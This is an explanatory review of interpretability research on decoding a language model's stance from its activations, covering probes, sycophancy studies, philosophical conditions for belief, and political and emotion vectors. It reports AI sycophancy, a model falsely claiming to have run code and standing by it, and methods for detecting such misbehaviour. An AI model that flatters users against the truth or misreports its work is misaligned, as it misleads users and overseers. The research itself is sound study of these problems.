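# Reading a language model's internal stance from its activations, call by call

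## Calls, activations and the three senses of a model's stance

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. In doing so it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which interpretability researchers study to find out how the model arrives at its answers. Some of these researchers try to read attitudes from the activations, such as whether the model treats a claim as true, which of two tasks it favours, whether a request puts it in something like distress, and whether it takes a conversation to be a test. They do this largely because a model's own statements about such matters are often unreliable, and developers want other evidence when deciding how far to trust a model.

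### What happens in one call

A call, or invocation, is one run of a model on a given context, from reading the input to finishing the output. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

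In each layer, attention heads fetch information from the streams of earlier tokens and write it into the stream of the current one. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position separately. Both add to the stream rather than replace it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer deletes it. The stream vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

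Write h(ℓ, p) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position p, with h(0, p) as the embedding. Apart from a rescaling before each part, one layer then does this:

h′(ℓ, p) = h(ℓ, p) + attention(h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, p))

h(ℓ + 1, p) = h′(ℓ, p) + MLP(h′(ℓ, p))

The attention term uses only positions 1 to p. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model then picks a token. If the user has set the "temperature" to 0, it always picks the most probable one. Otherwise, it draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and computes a new column of activations for it. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds of this, all within one call.

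### What passes from one call to the next

Very little carries over from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide to the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the caller sends the whole conversation again with every request. The caller may also write the earlier assistant turns, so the context can contain an opinion that the model never produced. A newer option lets the server keep the conversation, but it keeps only the text of the messages. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for its coding tool Claude Code says that the model retains nothing between requests.

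The one apparent exception is the key-value cache, which saves computation but adds no hidden memory in which an attitude might survive. Attention heads compute two vectors, a key and a value, from each token's residual stream, and servers store them for reuse. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that keys and values are fixed functions of that stream. When the researchers discarded the cache and recomputed it, six models of up to 4 billion parameters produced exactly the same tokens. (In layers whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent text, recomputing the keys also requires the token's place in the window.) The stream in turn follows from the text. According to *Prompt caching*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, cache entries have a minimum lifetime of five minutes or an hour, and only a request with an identical beginning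 can use them.

So a stance can reach the next call only through the text. If that call includes the earlier text unchanged, the model recomputes the activations that went with it, and a later answer can draw on them. But if the application has replaced the history with a summary, as Claude Code does in long sessions, the model can't recompute those activations.

### Choosing what to read

Qasim and colleagues also proved that the streams at any one layer, taken over all positions, fix the probabilities of the next token. That is the full state, and for a long prompt it runs to millions of numbers. A reading of a stance boils it down to a single score, typically like this:

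score = w · (average of h(ℓ, p) over the positions p in P)

Here w is a direction, a vector along which the property supposedly varies. Researchers usually obtain it by training a probe, a small classifier, on examples. The researcher also chooses the layer ℓ and the set of positions P. P is called the readout position and may be a single token or a span.

These choices matter because information moves between tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) followed a model answering factual questions and found that the model moves the answer from the stream of the correct-answer token to the stream of the last token. A reading at the last token can therefore miss the answer in an early layer and find it in a later one, even with the same text and the same model.

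The choice of where to read activations is partly a matter of convenience. In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) read layer 12 in one model and layer 25 in another because the tool they relied on was available only for those layers. They used the final prompt token when the model was about to judge a claim, and an average over all the generated tokens when it was explaining itself. They acknowledge that averaging can mix the model's deliberation with its verdict. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) avoids this by reading at the end of each sentence, which gives a series of readings instead of a single one. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes separate probes for the MLP outputs and the attention outputs as well as for the residual stream.

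"The model internally disagrees" is thus shorthand for a claim about a certain direction at a certain layer and position, in a certain call.

### What counts as a stance

A stance is an attitude towards a claim, an option, a task or a situation. A model that treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false has a stance towards that claim. A model that picks debugging over writing advertising copy whenever a user offers both has a preference between tasks. An affective stance might be a state that works like frustration, which sets in after the tenth failed attempt to write a program and makes the model more likely to take shortcuts. A model that takes a request to come from a safety evaluation rather than a customer has a view of its situation.

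The word "stance" does not imply that a model has humanlike beliefs or feelings. Shiromani and colleagues use "internal belief" as a convenient shorthand for alignment with a learned direction, not in the philosophical sense. Whether a vector can properly be called a belief is a separate question.

### Expressed, decoded and reported stance

Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney, and the model agrees, although the capital is Canberra. Agreeing with a user's view instead of answering accurately is called sycophancy, and it is common. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's simple statement of opinion led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and one model 95.1% of the time. The agreement is the model's expressed stance, the one its ordinary output shows.

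The decoded stance is what an outside method reads from the activations, and here it can contradict the model's answer. Pandey (2026) uses the Sydney case as an illustration in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. He collected activations at the last prompt token in twelve open-weight models, both when they assessed isolated statements and when a user pressed a false belief on them. Largely the same attention heads responded to falsehood in both settings. Pandey's interpretation is that the model registers the error but agrees anyway.

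Now the user asks whether the model really believed Sydney was the capital when it agreed. The reply is the reported stance. It is ordinary output text about the model's earlier stance, and it need not match either of the other two stances. The reply could state that the model had been sure of Sydney all along, which would agree with its earlier answer but contradict the probe. It could also report a doubt that no probe can find.

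*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a real case of a model's report being wrong. Qwen3.6-27B had falsely claimed to have executed some code, and it stood by the claim when the user followed up. The paper also tested how well such follow-up answers detect misbehaviour across five evaluations, including sycophancy and lying under pressure. It used AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model scored 0.776. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 0.796, and a version of the model trained specially to answer questions about itself scored 0.907. Asking therefore did well above chance, and activation oracles barely beat it on these tests. The scores somewhat overstate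 how reliable the reports are, because the researchers computed them from the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that denies everything still scores well if its denials are less confident when it has misbehaved.

The evidence does not establish that the decoded stance is the true one and that the other two hide it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model which adopts a user's false claim may be treating the claim as new information and giving it too much weight. They attributed the same false claims to different sources and found that four frontier models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than the user. They also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, although privacy should have weakened the effect if the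 models were agreeing to win approval. An older result in *When Truth Is Overridden* fits this account badly, because users who presented themselves as advanced swayed the models hardly more than beginners did.

Pandey's signal is compatible with both explanations. A trace of "this is false" might be a judgement that the model suppresses, or it might be information about Australia learned in training that remains in the residual stream after the user's assertion has outweighed it. Measuring the trace more accurately would not show which explanation is correct.

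Shiromani and colleagues face a related difficulty. They score the model's grasp of the truth on a neutral prompt, score its explanation under pressure from a user, and take the difference. The two scores come from different calls. In this design, the model "knows" the user is wrong if it gave a certain reading on the neutral prompt, and the design assumes that the same stance was present under pressure. The difference identified sycophantic answers with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.73, depending on the model.

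The Sydney example doesn't cover every kind of agreement. When a user states a contested opinion, there is no error to detect. Pandey found that agreeing with opinions and agreeing with factual errors involve overlapping heads but nearly perpendicular directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for factual sycophancy on opinion sycophancy and the reverse. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in a Gemma model and by 0.22 to 0.30 in a Llama model, so how much the two kinds of sycophancy differ depends on the model.

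### Why repeating a call is uninformative

A researcher might test how stable the decoded stance is by running the Sydney prompt a hundred times and reading the activations at the last prompt token each time. If the input and arithmetic are identical, she will get the same vector every time, because chance enters a call only when the program samples the first output token, after those activations have been computed. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the stance is stable.

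In practice the arithmetic often does differ. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests are being processed together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of the server's load, all 1,000 answers were the same. Scatter of this kind in a decoded score is instrument noise rather than a wavering attitude.

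The same mistake is harder to notice when a researcher rereads an old position later in the conversation. Because h(ℓ, p) depends only on tokens up to p, later tokens can't change it. Given the same arithmetic, the reading at the end of the user's first message is the same in the tenth turn as in the first, which makes caching possible. To test whether a stance has lasted through nine turns of argument, a researcher has to read at a new position, such as where the claim comes up again.

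A test of consistency must therefore vary the wording, the surrounding context, or the text that the model has sampled so far. Varying the sampled text works only at positions after the samples diverge. *Sycophantic Anchors* takes its readings at such positions, estimating at each sentence of the model's reasoning how strongly it leans towards the user's wrong answer. Readings from runs of the same prompt can then differ because the model has written different things. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, make the same distinction for outputs, between repeating an identical input and varying it, and add that a model can be consistently wrong.

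### What each kind of study can answer

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, which is why decoding alone cannot show that a stance does anything. Pandey therefore also intervened. When he silenced the shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B, its rate of sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts hardly moved, from 69% to 70%. That is evidence that the heads help the model resist a user's pressure. It leaves open whether the model could tell anyone about the signal they carry. Each design has its own question:

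| Design | Question it can answer | In the Sydney case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Do the activations at this layer and position carry information about the stance? | Does a probe separate false claims from true ones while the model agrees with both? |
| Intervention | Does the model use that information? | Does changing the signal change whether the model agrees? |
| Repeated measurement | Does the reading hold when wording, context or sampled text varies? | Does the score stay put when the user rephrases the claim or argues for it at length? |
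| Concept injection | Does the model notice a state that a researcher has planted? | If someone adds the direction for "false" to the activations, does the model mention it? |
| Comparison with self-reports | Do the model's statements about its state match a reading of that state? | Does the model admit to doubt in the calls where the probe finds it? |
| Audit | Do such readings expose problems in a model that a developer is about to release or has released? | Does the mismatch turn up in realistic use? |

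## Conceptual arguments about what a decoded vector must satisfy to be a stance

To call a probe's score the model's stance, a researcher has to assume that the stance lies along a direction, that the direction means the same thing in every context, that the model uses this direction, that the stance belongs to the model rather than to a character or a text, and that it lasts longer than one token. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. Philosophers have studied what would justify such assumptions, mostly for beliefs.

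### What a reading takes for granted

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that properties lie along directions, and it is easy to construct a case where it fails. Suppose a model records along one direction whether a sentence contains "not", and along another whether the claim is true once the "not" is removed. The true sentences "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is not the capital" then sit at opposite corners of a square, and the false sentences "Sydney is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" sit at the other two. No straight line separates the true corners from the false ones, so a linear probe for truth would fail even though the model's activations contain the information needed to tell them apart.

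A direction may also mean different things in different contexts. One that separates true from false in encyclopedia articles might separate "fits the plot" from "doesn't fit the plot" in a novel, and its meaning could even reverse during a conversation. If a direction works on one kind of text but fails on another, the assumption that its meaning stays the same is false. The assumption that the model uses the direction is false if a researcher can erase or reverse the component along w without changing the model's behavior.

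It is harder to establish that a decoded stance is the model's own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. However, the directions for the current speaker overlap with directions extracted from third-person stories. A direction for fear may therefore respond to a frightened character as well as to any state one could call the model's own. One check is to tell a model to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat and see whether its score for "the Earth is round" drops. If it does, the direction follows the view of whoever is speaking.

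The last assumption is that a stance outlasts the token at which it appears, since it would otherwise be hard to distinguish from a reaction to a word. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured persistence in five open models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active. The typical run grew longer with depth, then levelled off or shrank slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Shuffling the token positions removed most of this growth, so more frequent activation of deeper features does not fully explain it. Deleting one long-running feature reduced the similarity between activations along its run by 3% to 13%, while deleting an active but short-lived feature changed it by less than 1%.

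Deep layers thus carry some information across text, though these features were not selected as stances. Cagnetta and Acevedo also point out that a model may encode the same variable along one direction at one token and another direction at a later token. A fixed probe could therefore miss a stance that the model still encodes. The assumption that stances persist is false only if a new probe trained at the later token also fails to detect the stance.

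### Logging a system's attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) wants to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, a far more ambitious goal than producing a single score. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Such an explanation must identify the proposition as well as the active concepts, because a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It must also identify the attitude, because a lending system might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group either because it takes this to be a fact or because it has this as a goal.

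Chalmers sets the challenge of "thought logging", which means building a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes over time. His sample log for a game of chess lists the goal of winning, the judgement (with a confidence of 0.8) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log could be endless, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One way to keep it finite is to log only occurrent attitudes, the ones active at a given time. Chalmers locates these in a neural network's activations, and he locates dispositional attitudes, which are dormant until something calls them up, in its weights.

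A model's disposition to judge that Canberra is the capital of Australia is in its weights, so it stays the same across calls and persists even when no one is using the model. A probe reads the occurrent judgement, which the model has to form again in every call.

Philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something mostly appeal to information, to use, or to both. A state represents cats on an information-based theory if it correlates with cats, and on a use-based theory if it drives behaviour directed at cats. Probing relies on information and steering on use, and Chalmers is more confident of a reading when both support it. His example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read the colour of the tile on a given square from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent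 the other colour, its moves suited the altered board.

Existing methods are far from producing a full log. To train a probe, a researcher must already know which proposition to look for and whether it is true in each training example. Probes suit belief-like attitudes, and it is not obvious how to extend them to goals. Sparse autoencoders find features that researchers did not specify in advance, but these are mostly concepts, and their labels can mislead. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic. It could be a goal of flattering the user, but it could equally be a trace of flattering behaviour, which doesn't require the concept of flattery. Feng and colleagues (2024) got closer to whole propositions. They used one probe for names, one for countries and one for which name goes with which country, and combined them into statements such as "Greg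 lives in Italy". This works only for the kinds of statement that the researchers have prepared for.

Chalmers defines "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, in reply to the objection that AI systems have no minds and therefore no attitudes. On his definition, even a thermostat has a goal (70 degrees) and a representation of the current temperature. Others object that the algorithm already explains everything the system does. Chalmers accepts that the algorithm may often predict behaviour better, but thinks that people would struggle to follow an algorithmic explanation and that it would leave out why the system acted.

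The objection most relevant to consistency is that a model's verdict often depends on how the user phrases the question. Chalmers takes this to suggest that the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief, much like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. If so, a probe whose score changes with the wording may be a good probe of an unstable attitude. To tell such a probe from a bad one, a researcher would have to check whether the model's behaviour changes with the same rewordings.

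### Four conditions for a belief, tried on one probe

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Suppose a researcher builds a probe by feeding a model a thousand statements about cities, half of them true, and recording the activations at the last token in a middle layer. She takes w to be the average vector for the true statements minus the average for the false ones, and rescales the probe's scores to run from 0 to 1.

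The probe is right 95% of the time on new statements about cities, so it does well on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, but they require it only on questions where the researcher knows the answer and the model should too. The weakness of the test is that truth on such questions coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners, and the probe may have found one of those.

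Coherence requires the scores to respect logic and probability, at least roughly. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.8 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", it fails, because the two scores should add up to 1. It may have learned only that "Canberra" and "capital" go together. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure in real probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negations.

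Coherence also covers paraphrases and combinations. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a probe that can handle two sentences separately should also handle them joined by "and". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But coherence alone can't identify the model's beliefs, because what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some imaginary world, could be about as coherent as what the model believes.

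The researcher retrains the probe with negations included, and now it passes. She then tries it on comparisons of numbers, such as "seven is larger than two", and it gets 10% right. The activations must contain the information, since reversing w would get 90% right. But Herrmann and Levinstein count a reversed direction as a different way of decoding, so the probe fails on uniformity, which requires the same decoding to work in every domain. They call this requirement pragmatic, because the probe is meant to read beliefs on matters where the researcher doesn't know the truth, and there she couldn't tell whether to reverse w. They also mention weak evidence against uniformity in real models from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction of truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Better methods might still find a uniform scheme, for instance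 if a theory predicted which layer to read for which sentence.

Suppose she finds a direction that works for both topics. To test whether the model uses it, she tells the model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. As the model processes this, she pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it relied on the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella, either it doesn't use the representation or it also stores the fact elsewhere. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a noun from plural to singular should change the verb, but a true belief helps both an honest model and a deceptive one, and they will give different answers based on it.

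These conditions fit beliefs better than other stances. A preference is neither true nor false, so accuracy has no direct counterpart for preferences. Coherence does, since scores that rank debugging above translation and translation above copywriting should also rank debugging above copywriting. The conditions also don't settle whether a stance belongs to the model or to a character it plays. A helpful assistant character with mostly true beliefs would meet all four, whether or not the model has any beliefs apart from the character's. Herrmann and Levinstein set no condition on persistence. They think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single run of the model, but consider both the philosophy and the measurements too unsettled to say more.

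### Perspective as a slow variable

In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, Hongju Pae (2026) treats persistence as one of the defining features of a perspective. The idea comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. To an anxious person, the whole street looks threatening from the start, without their first seeing it as neutral and then judging it. Pae proposes that a perspective is a variable inside an agent that changes slowly and influences everything the agent does, while a faster process chooses the next action.

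The agents that Pae built are tiny. Each one moves around a grid with three zones, which differ only in how noisy the agent's observations are. It gets no reward and learns by trying to predict its next observation. A fast variable z encodes what it observes now, and a slow variable g, made up of 12 numbers, builds up history:

g(t) = (1 − d) · g(t − 1) + d · candidate(t)

The candidate comes from the current observation and the last action, and d limits how far g can move in one step. Training also penalises rapid changes in g, and Pae prevented the learning signal for action choice from shaping g. After 48,000 steps of training, the agents spent nearly all their time in the quietest zone.

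Pae then swapped the noise levels of the quietest and noisiest zones every 40 steps and projected g onto the difference between its averages under the two arrangements. This projection gives the same kind of score as a probe. The score moved gradually after each swap, and its path depended on the direction of the change. This is hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. The randomness of the agent's action choices, by contrast, fluctuated quickly and differed little between the two directions.

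The update rule and the training penalty both enforce the slowness, so it is not a discovery. The score's rise after one swap and fall after the other are also unsurprising, because any slow variable that registers the noise would do the same. The evidence for hysteresis is the difference in shape between the two paths, which Pae describes using medians over five training runs.

*Same World, Differently Given* (Pae, 2026) makes a stronger claim about a later version, in which g also rescales the agent's perceptual code, so that the agent can encode the same observation differently after different histories. Across 30 runs, the main axis along which the codes for 25 fixed observations varied rotated by a median of 25.5 degrees when Pae replaced a blank g with one that the agent had built up through experience. After a period of disturbance, g showed only a trend (p = 0.075) towards a lasting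 reduction in how readily it changed. Pae contrasts g with an ideal estimate of the state of the world. Two agents with the same ideal estimate should act identically however they arrived at it, whereas a perspective is supposed to reflect the agent's history.

It is unclear how much of this an agent learns. In *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, Pae (2026) measured how well a variable's present state predicts its own future as a whole. For g, the value was 1.42 in trained agents and 2.98 in untrained ones. A high value therefore comes with the recurrent architecture, which feeds a state back into itself, and isn't evidence of a learned perspective. Pae also acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of a perspective from those of learned recurrence in general.

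Pae suggests that a similar variable might track shifts in a conversation if someone added it to a language model, but has not tried this. Pae's agent can encode the same observation differently after two different histories, because g has kept a trace of what happened. A standard transformer has no such variable between calls, so the history has to be part of the input. If two conversations went differently but the application now sends the same text for both, the activations are the same too, given the same arithmetic. The order of events can still matter while the full transcript is in the context, and a decoded score could then show something like hysteresis, but only because the trace is in the text, so deleting the text removes it.

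*Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (Omer Haq, 2026) adds a real carrier between calls, a state of 64 numbers attached to a frozen copy of GPT-2 small. After each question and answer, a learned rule updates the state, which then adjusts the model for the next question. The system was tested on a series of clues that ruled out candidates for a hidden code, and then had to name the code with none of the clues in its context. It scored 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points below a model that could reread all the clues when there were 16 candidates, and 20.9 points below when there were 32. Unlike a key-value cache, this state has a fixed size and depends on exchanges that are no longer in the context. A researcher would need the state as well as the prompt to explain a stance decoded from such a system.

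### Whether a report needs a lasting subject

In *Missing the Subject*, Daria Zakharova argues that language models can't introspect because they lack continuity. Introspection takes time and yields knowledge of one's own states, so the same subject must both have the state and judge it. She draws on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, on which a subject persists through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires that cause one another in the right way. A language model has only a record of the conversation, which software adds to each new prompt, and successive replies may even come from different data centres. A model can play a character who introspects, just as an author can write an introspective diary for a character who doesn't exist, and the author may not be introspecting while writing it. Zakharova doesn't deny that models have rich internal representations, but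 she argues that these representations belong to no lasting subject.

Zakharova argues against what Comsa and Shanahan (2025) call a "lightweight" account of introspection. In Kammerer and Frankish's (2023) version, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. This definition doesn't require persistence, so a process that begins and ends within one call could qualify. She concedes that some will think even a subject that exists for a single pass through the network could introspect, and she offers them a separate argument.

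This argument depends on the possibility of being wrong about whose state one is reporting. A person who feels hungry can be wrong about what the feeling is, but can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. Zakharova thinks models can be wrong about whose state it is. Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a passage and then estimate its own temperature setting, which it sometimes got right. But it could have done so by judging the passage's style, and the same reasoning would work on a passage by another model. Kammerer and Frankish themselves exclude a similar case, in which a scientist works out her own mental state from brain scans.

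Zakharova is right that only text links the calls, but a model can do more with that text than a reader can with a diary, because it recomputes its earlier activations from any text the application resends unchanged. Misidentification is still possible. A developer can insert an assistant turn that another model wrote, and the model will compute activations for that turn too. If the user then asks what the model was thinking when it wrote the turn, it may describe the state that reading the turn produced.

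A functional notion of report avoids much of this, because it requires only that the state cause the statement within one call. It needs neither memory of earlier calls nor a subject that lasts beyond the present one. Suppose a researcher changes a model's activations without changing the context, and the model's description of its state changes to match. Unless the change simply pushed those words into the output, the description contains information that no one could have gotten from the context alone. Researchers test for this causal link by planting a state and asking the model about it.

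Zakharova would call this self-monitoring, which a network of thermostats also does when it sends room temperatures to the owner's phone. The comparison counts against claims that a model knows itself or that its reports are evidence of consciousness. A developer deciding how far to trust a model's statements needs only self-monitoring, since a thermostat's reading is useful if it changes with the temperature.

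## Probes trained on labelled and contrasting examples

Researchers decode most stances with a probe they have trained on examples they chose, so a score can be only as specific as the contrast between those examples. If every false sentence in the training set mentions Sydney, the probe may detect mentions of Sydney rather than falsehood. Researchers therefore spend much of their effort choosing examples and ruling out simpler explanations of the result.

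### From examples to a direction

Suppose a researcher wants to read from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. She writes pairs of statements that differ in truth but are otherwise as similar as possible, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and does the same for many other countries. She then runs the model on each statement, records the activation vector at the last token in one layer, and labels it true or false.

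The simplest direction is again the average for the true statements minus the average for the false ones, called a difference of means. With three numbers per vector instead of thousands, two true statements might give (2, 1, 5) and (4, 1, 3), and two false ones (1, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 4). Then:

mean of the true statements = (3, 1, 4)

mean of the false statements = (1, 2, 4)

w = (3, 1, 4) − (1, 2, 4) = (2, −1, 0)

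Now a new call gives the vector (3, 2, 6). To score it, she multiplies it by w entry by entry and adds up the results:

score = 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 + 0 × 6 = 4

The true statements score 5 on average and the false ones 0, so a natural threshold is 2.5. The new statement scores 4, so the probe classifies it as true. That score is four fifths of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones, but it is not a probability. The third number gets no weight because its average is the same in both groups, however much it varies within them.

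Logistic regression also produces a direction, but it adjusts w and a constant b until the predicted probabilities, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), fit the labels as well as possible. Unlike a difference of means, it takes account of how the entries vary together. Ridge regression suits labels that are numbers, such as a politician's position between left and right. It looks for the w that minimises

sum of (y − w·h)² + λ|w|²

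where y is the label and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples could fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

Which method works best depends on the property. For truth, a difference of means can match a learned classifier, according to Marks and Tegmark, as cited in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). Party allegiance seems less simple. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats, and concluded that the single axis between the two parties' average activations doesn't capture the whole partisan representation.

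### Choosing the layer and testing on new material

Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer and compare them on examples left out of training. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.89 between layers 5 and 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and then levelled off. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which builds on the same probes, reports 0.935 at layer 18, from 190,491 tweets. Picking the best of 32 layers on the same examples used for the final test slightly inflates the result, so a careful study chooses the layer on separate data. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), for example, took directions for eight emotions from 7,417 labelled texts and then chose each model's layer in a separate validation step.

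A probe from an unsuitable layer can still score highly on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and got near-perfect results from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers, trained on the same data, handled negation well. The early probes may have learned only which words go together, and adding "not" doesn't change that.

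Testing a probe on held-out topics is better than testing it on held-out sentences. If nine sentences about Australia are in the training set and a tenth is in the test set, a probe can do well by recognising Australian place names. Holding out whole kinds of text makes the test harder still. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that truth probes for medical questions still worked when the wording became more or less formal or technical, but that negation or a change of corpus could make them fail.

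For the Sydney case, the most important gap is between detecting factual falsehoods and detecting flattery. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying. Probes trained on all the data together did well on every type. So some directions cover both factual truth and sycophancy, but training on factual statements alone doesn't find them. Transfer was better in base models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants, and the paper infers that chat training makes the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. This is compatible with the shared attention heads that Pandey found, because heads can overlap even when directions differ.

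### A left-right axis in three models

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used ridge regression to look for a political axis in Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Their labels came from DW-NOMINATE, which scores US lawmakers from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. They used the scores of 552 politicians, comprising everyone who served in the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. For each politician, they asked the model to generate a statement by that person and began its answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head and trained one probe per head (1,024 for Llama-2) on half of the politicians, then used it to predict the scores of the other half.

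The best single heads reached rank correlations of 0.846 to 0.861 with the voting scores. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to 0.870 in Llama-2, 0.864 in Mistral and 0.885 in Vicuna. Most of the good heads were in the middle layers. Small non-linear networks did little or no better than linear probes. Shuffling the scores among the politicians lowered the correlation to about 0.15, which serves as the chance level.

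Shuffling is a weak baseline, though, because it also destroys the information about party. A probe that detected only party, and ordered politicians at random within each one, would have a rank correlation of 0.75 if the two parties were equal in size and didn't overlap on the scale. The reported figures are higher, so the probes apparently detect some differences within parties, but fewer than a correlation of 0.87 might suggest.

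The models could also have memorised the scores along with the names. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets instead of politicians. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' slant, which memorised voting scores can't explain. Adding the learned directions to the heads while the models wrote essays on nine policy issues also shifted the essays' slant as intended. The correlation between the strength of this intervention and the slant of the essay was 0.61 in Llama-2 and about 0.4 in the other two models.

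Kim and colleagues then read the probes token by token while a model wrote an essay on immigration. The score leaned liberal where the essay gave the arguments of immigration's supporters and conservative where it turned to the opponents. The probes are probably tracking the view being presented at each point, rather than a wavering stance in the model. This fits their training, since all the labels described the views of people the model was imitating.

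### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their procedure in detail. Claude was told to write short stories about a character who feels a given emotion, without ever using the word for it. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The researchers read the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the model and averaged it from the 50th token of each story onwards, assuming that the emotion is clear by then. The vector for an emotion was the average over its stories minus the average over all the stories.

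Such a vector can also contain features of the stories that are unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions that together accounted for half of the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

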